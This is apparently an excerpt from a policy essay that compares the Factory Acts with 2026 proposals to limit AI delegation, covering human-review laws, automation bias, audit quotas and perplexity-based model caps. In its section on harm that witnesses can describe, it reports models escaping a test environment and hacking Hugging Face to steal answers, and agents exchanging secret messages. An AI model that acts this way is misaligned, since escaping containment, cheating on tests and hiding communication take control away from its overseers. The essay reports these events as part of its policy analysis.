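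A small group of workers can still have power over an employer if no work can be completed without them. Suppose an insurer employs 500 claims clerks and AI can replace 480 of them, but the law requires one of the other 20 to approve every refusal. The insurer could ignore a strike by the 480, but a strike by the 20 would prevent it from refusing any claims. A limit on delegation could therefore give workers the power to defend that limit. They would have to win the law without that power, and the ten-hours movement took about 17 years to win its law, so unions have a strong reason to press for a limit while firms still need most of their members.

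Workers also have mixed interests, as mill workers did. An employee who lets AI write her reports may like the time it saves. She could support a rule against replacing people with AI but oppose one that made her write the reports herself again.

### Voters, politicians and shareholders

Unlike most factory workers in 1847, today's workers can vote, and many of them are uneasy about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Many of the concerned adults might support limits on delegation, but the question didn't mention any drawbacks of limiting AI. People might answer differently if limits meant waiting three weeks for a clerk to settle an insurance claim.

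On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office.

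The announcement refers to systems that surpass human intelligence, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, uses a wider definition. It includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This might cover models already on sale, in which case the bill would remove AI from many offices. If courts read the definition more narrowly, an insurer could keep delegating every decision to a system just below the threshold. Under either reading, the bill would restrict systems based on their capabilities, regardless of how employers use them.

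The bill had not become law by early December. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar had named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban seems more likely to pass than the original bill, and Parliament also began with a narrow law, for pauper apprentices. But the ban is further from a limit on AI in ordinary workplaces.

Campaigns against data centres also attract people with grievances other than AI delegation. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). By July, according to Guggenheim, the idea was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. Someone who doesn't want a data centre next door can support a moratorium without having a view on whether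 AI should decide insurance claims. Some Tory squires similarly joined the ten-hours movement because of their quarrel with the manufacturers over the Corn Laws.

The squires, however, had seats in Parliament and drew most of their income from farmland, so they could vote to restrict cotton mills without much risk to their rents. An equally powerful group that AI companies do not enrich is harder to find today. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI and that a record third of the country's wealth is tied to those shares. Voters who fear losing their jobs to AI may also have pensions invested in AI companies.

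Other opponents argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead, or that any international agreement would become a kind of tyranny. The federal government has sometimes acted despite such arguments. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, it suspended two of Anthropic's models entirely for several weeks and made OpenAI delay a full release. Officials made those decisions about dangerous capabilities case by case, with few published rules.

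Economists may be easier to win over than they were in the 1830s, when Senior predicted that a ten-hour day would ruin the mills. Guggenheim reports that more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures called in July for action on the disruption AI could cause. Daron Acemoglu, a leading economist, told him that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. But economists who expect displacement can favour retraining or benefits instead of limits on AI.

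### Harm that witnesses can describe

Campaigners for AI limits in 2026 could point to particular events, as Sadler's witnesses did in 1832. The main one was a breach that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Two of its models escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers.

Sanders's office describes over 1,000 agents exchanging tens of thousands of secret messages, one of which read "We should obey collective". The July statement came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill about five weeks after that. On the same day, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the recent incidents a warning shot.

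The evidence was harder to dismiss as biased than Sadler's. Opponents of the ten-hour day could say that the short-time committees had coached his witnesses, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a story about losing control of its own models. Hugging Face had also already detected the intrusion and reported it to the police.

But nobody had been injured, and Amodei says this made the incident easy to dismiss. It was also evidence about AI that disobeys, so a legislator who takes it seriously will want stronger containment, better testing and perhaps slower development. None of these would affect an insurer whose obedient AI system settles every claim while the staff gradually forget how to settle claims themselves.

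Errors by automated systems are more relevant evidence because they have victims. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parents who had lost their savings or homes could tell a parliamentary committee what had happened to them, much as the mill children had.

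An argument from errors gets weaker as the systems improve, though. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse one claim in a hundred and AI wrongly refuses one in a thousand. Out of 100,000 claims, the clerks would make 1,000 mistakes and the AI 100, so a law that kept the clerks would lead to 900 more people being wrongly refused. The argument for the Factory Acts did not weaken in this way, because better machinery did not make a fourteen-hour day any easier for a child.

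The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue even if AI made no errors, and no single claimant could testify to it. Campaigners would have to rely on statistics, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of decisions that people still make. If legislators were convinced only after those figures had fallen a long way, workers would by then have lost much of the power to strike that helped the ten-hours movement be heard.

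## Whether limits on AI delegation could be defined and enforced

An hour was a convenient unit for a factory law because it was the same length in every mill, anyone with a clock could measure it, and an owner could not redefine it. Even so, Parliament took from 1802 to 1850 to write a limit that an inspector could check by seeing whether a mill was lit after hours.

Delegation to AI has no unit as simple as the working hour, which the Factory Acts limited. A law could require a person to make certain decisions, cap the share of work that AI does, tax the use of AI, bar it from named occupations, or limit how capable the models may be. Inspectors would have to check something different in each case.

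### Decisions reserved for people

Most existing laws that limit delegation require a human decision. The table gives the main European rules and a selection from the American states.

| Rule | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, GDPR, Article 22 | Step in on request after software alone has made a serious decision | May 2018 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee high-risk systems, with the power to override or stop them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
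| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | Decide, as a licensed clinician, before a health insurer denies, delays or modifies care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |
| Illinois, therapy law | Make the therapeutic decisions and conduct the therapy, as a licensed professional | August 2025 |
| Arizona, health insurance law | Review each medical denial individually, as a medical director | July 2026 |
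| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Understand the output and be able to change a decision on jobs, pay, loans, housing, education or health care; otherwise the firm must usually offer an opt-out or an appeal | January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A firm may still automate the decision when a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person consents. With a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene. An insurer that meets one of these conditions could let software settle every claim, as long as somebody reviews the decision when a customer objects.

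Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that European technology laws use the language of rights mainly to manage risk and keep institutions stable. Article 22 fits that description fairly well, since it gives an unhappy customer a second opinion but lets the insurer automate the rest.

A firm might try to escape the Article by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2018 guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human involvement in dismissing some drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. That December the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies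 heavily on it. Otherwise the lender could have claimed that a person made the decision, and the agency could have claimed that it only supplied a score.

These rulings took years and needed people willing to bring a case. The Act of 1819 also relied on people coming forward, though a driver who has already lost his job has less to fear than a piecer did. The maximum fine is also far heavier than under the 1819 Act, at 4% of a firm's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

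Article 14 of the AI Act goes further by requiring developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop the system. Employers and public bodies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The high-risk list includes hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not an ordinary insurer's handling of claims.

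None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Liu 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*).

California's health insurance law is narrower, but it covers delays and modifications as well as denials. If it covered only denials, an insurer's software could keep requesting documents until the patient gave up. Limits have been harder to enact in employment. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, leaving only the weaker privacy rules in the table.

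### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A human decision protects people only if the human would sometimes disagree with the AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showing them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the supposed AI was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

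The researchers invented the AI, no patient's health depended on the answers, and few hospitals would buy a system that made so many errors. But the participants were specialists doing their usual job, and a single wrong suggestion misled most of them.

The pattern is similar in offices. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, which investigated the system, pointed to the clerks' lack of time and their worry about how supervisors would react, though the low rate could also mean that the scores were good.

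Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. A tool there scores calls about possible abuse, and for a time a fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had heard the caller's story and could look up the family's records, so they had a basis for their own judgment. A claims clerk who sees only the AI's summary has much less information to judge it by.

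Human review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

In an invented example, an insurer's AI refuses 100,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes but also overturns 1% of the correct refusals fixes 90 decisions and makes 999 new mistakes. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 1,009. Most claimants would happily accept having a claim approved by mistake, but the insurer would press the reviewer to overturn fewer refusals, and a reviewer who never overturned any would look more accurate.

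The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that their presence makes a flawed system look safe. His argument is strong for decisions where only accuracy matters, but weaker if the law is meant to preserve people's ability to make the decision themselves, because that requires some people to keep practising.

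### What a fixed working day would look like

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each test with a list of approved diagnoses and passed the mismatches to a doctor, who signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and denied no one care, because it took place after treatment. The software was much simpler than modern AI, but under a law that asks only for a doctor's decision, doctors could sign off the output of either just as quickly.

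According to the records, a doctor had decided every case, just as a relay mill's records had nobody working more than ten hours. To prove that a doctor had not actually decided a case, an inspector would have to show what the doctor was thinking while signing, and the main witnesses would be the doctor and the employer.

Parliament ended the relay system by setting a fixed working day, so inspectors didn't have to track each worker's hours. A similar rule for insurers could cap how many refusals one qualified person may sign in a day. Someone who spent ten minutes on each could sign 48 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 6,250 working days, or about 150 doctors working full-time for two months, instead of the 100 hours they took at 1.2 seconds each.

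An inspector could check such a rule by comparing the number of refusals the insurer sent with the number of doctors on its payroll. Customers have copies of the refusal letters, so the insurer could not easily hide how many it sent. The rule would also remove most of the gain from cheating, because an insurer that has to pay 150 doctors anyway saves little by hurrying them.

Requiring ten minutes of a doctor's time for each refusal would be expensive. If that time costs $30, an insurer will pay a doubtful $20 bill rather than have a doctor refuse it, and premiums will rise a little. A doctor could also sign all 48 of the day's refusals in the first minute, without reviewing them, and do nothing until five o'clock.

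An inspectorate could partly address careless checking by borrowing a method from airports, where X-ray scanners sometimes add the image of a gun or a bomb to a real bag and record whether the screener notices. The inspectorate could plant wrong refusals among the decisions that the insurer's staff review. Genuine mistakes may be too rare to judge a reviewer by, but out of 20 planted ones a careful reviewer might find 16, while one who signs without reading would find none. The insurer might use AI to spot the planted cases and tip off its staff, as mills once posted a lookout for the inspector. But it would have to organise this fraud across a whole department.

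### Shares of work, taxes and closed occupations

A cap on the share of tasks that a firm automates would resemble the Factory Acts more closely because it would limit a quantity, but someone would first have to count the tasks. Liu points out that employment statistics record whether a worker has a job, but generally not whether her tasks, pace or freedom to decide have changed. In his example, robots take over transport inside a warehouse while the same people continue picking and packing. An inspector would find it harder to see software that drafts a clerk's letters than to see these robots.

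Firms could also define tasks in ways that keep them under a cap. Suppose a claims clerk has five tasks and AI takes over three, or 60%. If the firm splits the remaining two into four smaller ones, AI does three tasks out of seven, or 43%, which is under a 50% cap. Counting hours instead of tasks doesn't help much. AI may finish in seconds what used to take the clerk all morning, so its share of hours worked would be close to zero. The law would need an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and for a new product, no person may ever have done the work.

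The tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend runs into the same problem, because it requires a count of automated positions. These would be hard to count at an insurer that opened last year with 20 employees and a great deal of AI, and has never dismissed anyone. A government could tax AI use directly, perhaps by the token, the unit of text that AI companies normally bill for. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The tax on the same letter would therefore depend on which model wrote it, and a token used to correct a spelling mistake would be taxed as much as one used to refuse an insurance claim. Governments already count employees and wages, so they could cut the taxes on employing people much more easily than they could tax companies for not employing them.

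Bans in named occupations are easier to define. Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and lets that professional use AI mainly for administration and other support. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. An inspector can pose as a client to see whether a person or an AI answers. The state already keeps a list of licensed therapists and has a department that disciplines them.

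The ban is weaker against general chatbots. A lonely person can tell one about his divorce every night without its maker having to call this therapy. Rules of this kind also tend to protect occupations that are already organised, such as doctors and therapists, who have licences to defend, rather than unlicensed ones such as claims clerks. Parliament likewise left badly organised trades out of the Factory Acts for decades, and Sidney Webb thought conditions in those trades worsened as a result.

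### A limit on the models themselves

A law could limit what AI companies build instead of regulating employers. The limit could be expressed in a unit proposed from within the industry. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over the passage is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining. Lower is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from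 about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 45%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a pretraining loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability reaches about a half. He wants developers to promise not to pass certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months.

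Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of a general capability index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

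| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress made between the two releases.

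Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the number worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z and so gives it a probability of zero. The loss on a zero probability is infinite, so one Z in the test passage makes the average loss infinite and gives the model the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and they doubt that everybody would agree on what counts as cheating.

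Even honest companies can report different scores for equally skilled models. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. The first treats the word as one token and has a loss of 1.39 per token. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of a half, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. A shared test that divides the total loss by the number of letters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create one fairly easily.

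The third objection concerns what developers would do under the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, says that Kaplan expects them to work more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that developers could also spend the waiting time on better training methods. Mill owners responded similarly to the ten-hour day by running their machines faster.

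Kaplan would add three measurements: the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors based inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity isn't enough, and warn that discoveries left unused because of the limit would accumulate and could leak or come into use all at once. They still favour adopting the limit, because companies and auditors could improve a rough standard later. The Factory Acts give this view some support, since Parliament wrote most of the useful clauses of the 1844 Act after mills had evaded earlier rules.

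But Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify a first limit, anyone to check on the companies or a penalty. Even the Act of 1802 had all three. If governments supplied them, the limit would be the easiest on the list to enforce, because so few companies train the strongest models, but it would do the least to reduce delegation.

### Suppliers abroad and the time available

AI work is much easier to move abroad than textile production was when Samuel Slater had to cross the Atlantic and rebuild the Strutts' machines from memory. An insurer can send a claim to an AI service in another country and have the answer in seconds, but a rule about its decisions still binds it wherever its computers are. A health insurer that sells policies in California has to obey California's law. The AI Act likewise covers a foreign firm if people in the EU use its system's output, which is somewhat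 like the British ban on imported phosphorus matches.

National limits on AI delegation are weaker where the work itself can be imported. A company can buy translations, software or bookkeeping from a country without such limits, and customs officers could not check how they were made, just as they could not with cloth. A national rule is therefore most practical for decisions about a country's own residents, such as those on claims, benefits, medical care and jobs.

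Limits on capability are harder to enforce, because developers publish the weights of many strong models for anyone to download, and no inspector can recall a file once people have copied it. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best of these models, a Chinese one, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If the leading companies stopped and everyone else continued at the same speed, the lead would be gone in about three months. It might last longer, since followers learn partly from the leaders' models.

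Governments have so far agreed on little that would help. In September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris Call followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies. In the text, published by the Dutch government as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise that frontier models cross borders and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised ways to shut their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power. It sets no common limit, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Countries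 outside the match treaty lost customers, but the Paris Call imposes no comparable loss on non-signatories.

Parliament took 51 years to get from the first Act in 1802 to the Act of 1853 that closed the gap for children, and for 31 of those years there were no paid inspectors. Machines improved throughout, but an owner who wanted the new ones had to buy and install them. On Cotra and Denain's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss now falls as far in seven weeks as it used to fall in a year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the first of the Act's human-oversight duties will apply more than six years after the proposal. Firms adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it, and at most a fifth of American businesses were using it by May 2026, which gives legislators some time. But an insurer that already sends its claims to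 an AI service can switch to a stronger model overnight without installing new equipment.
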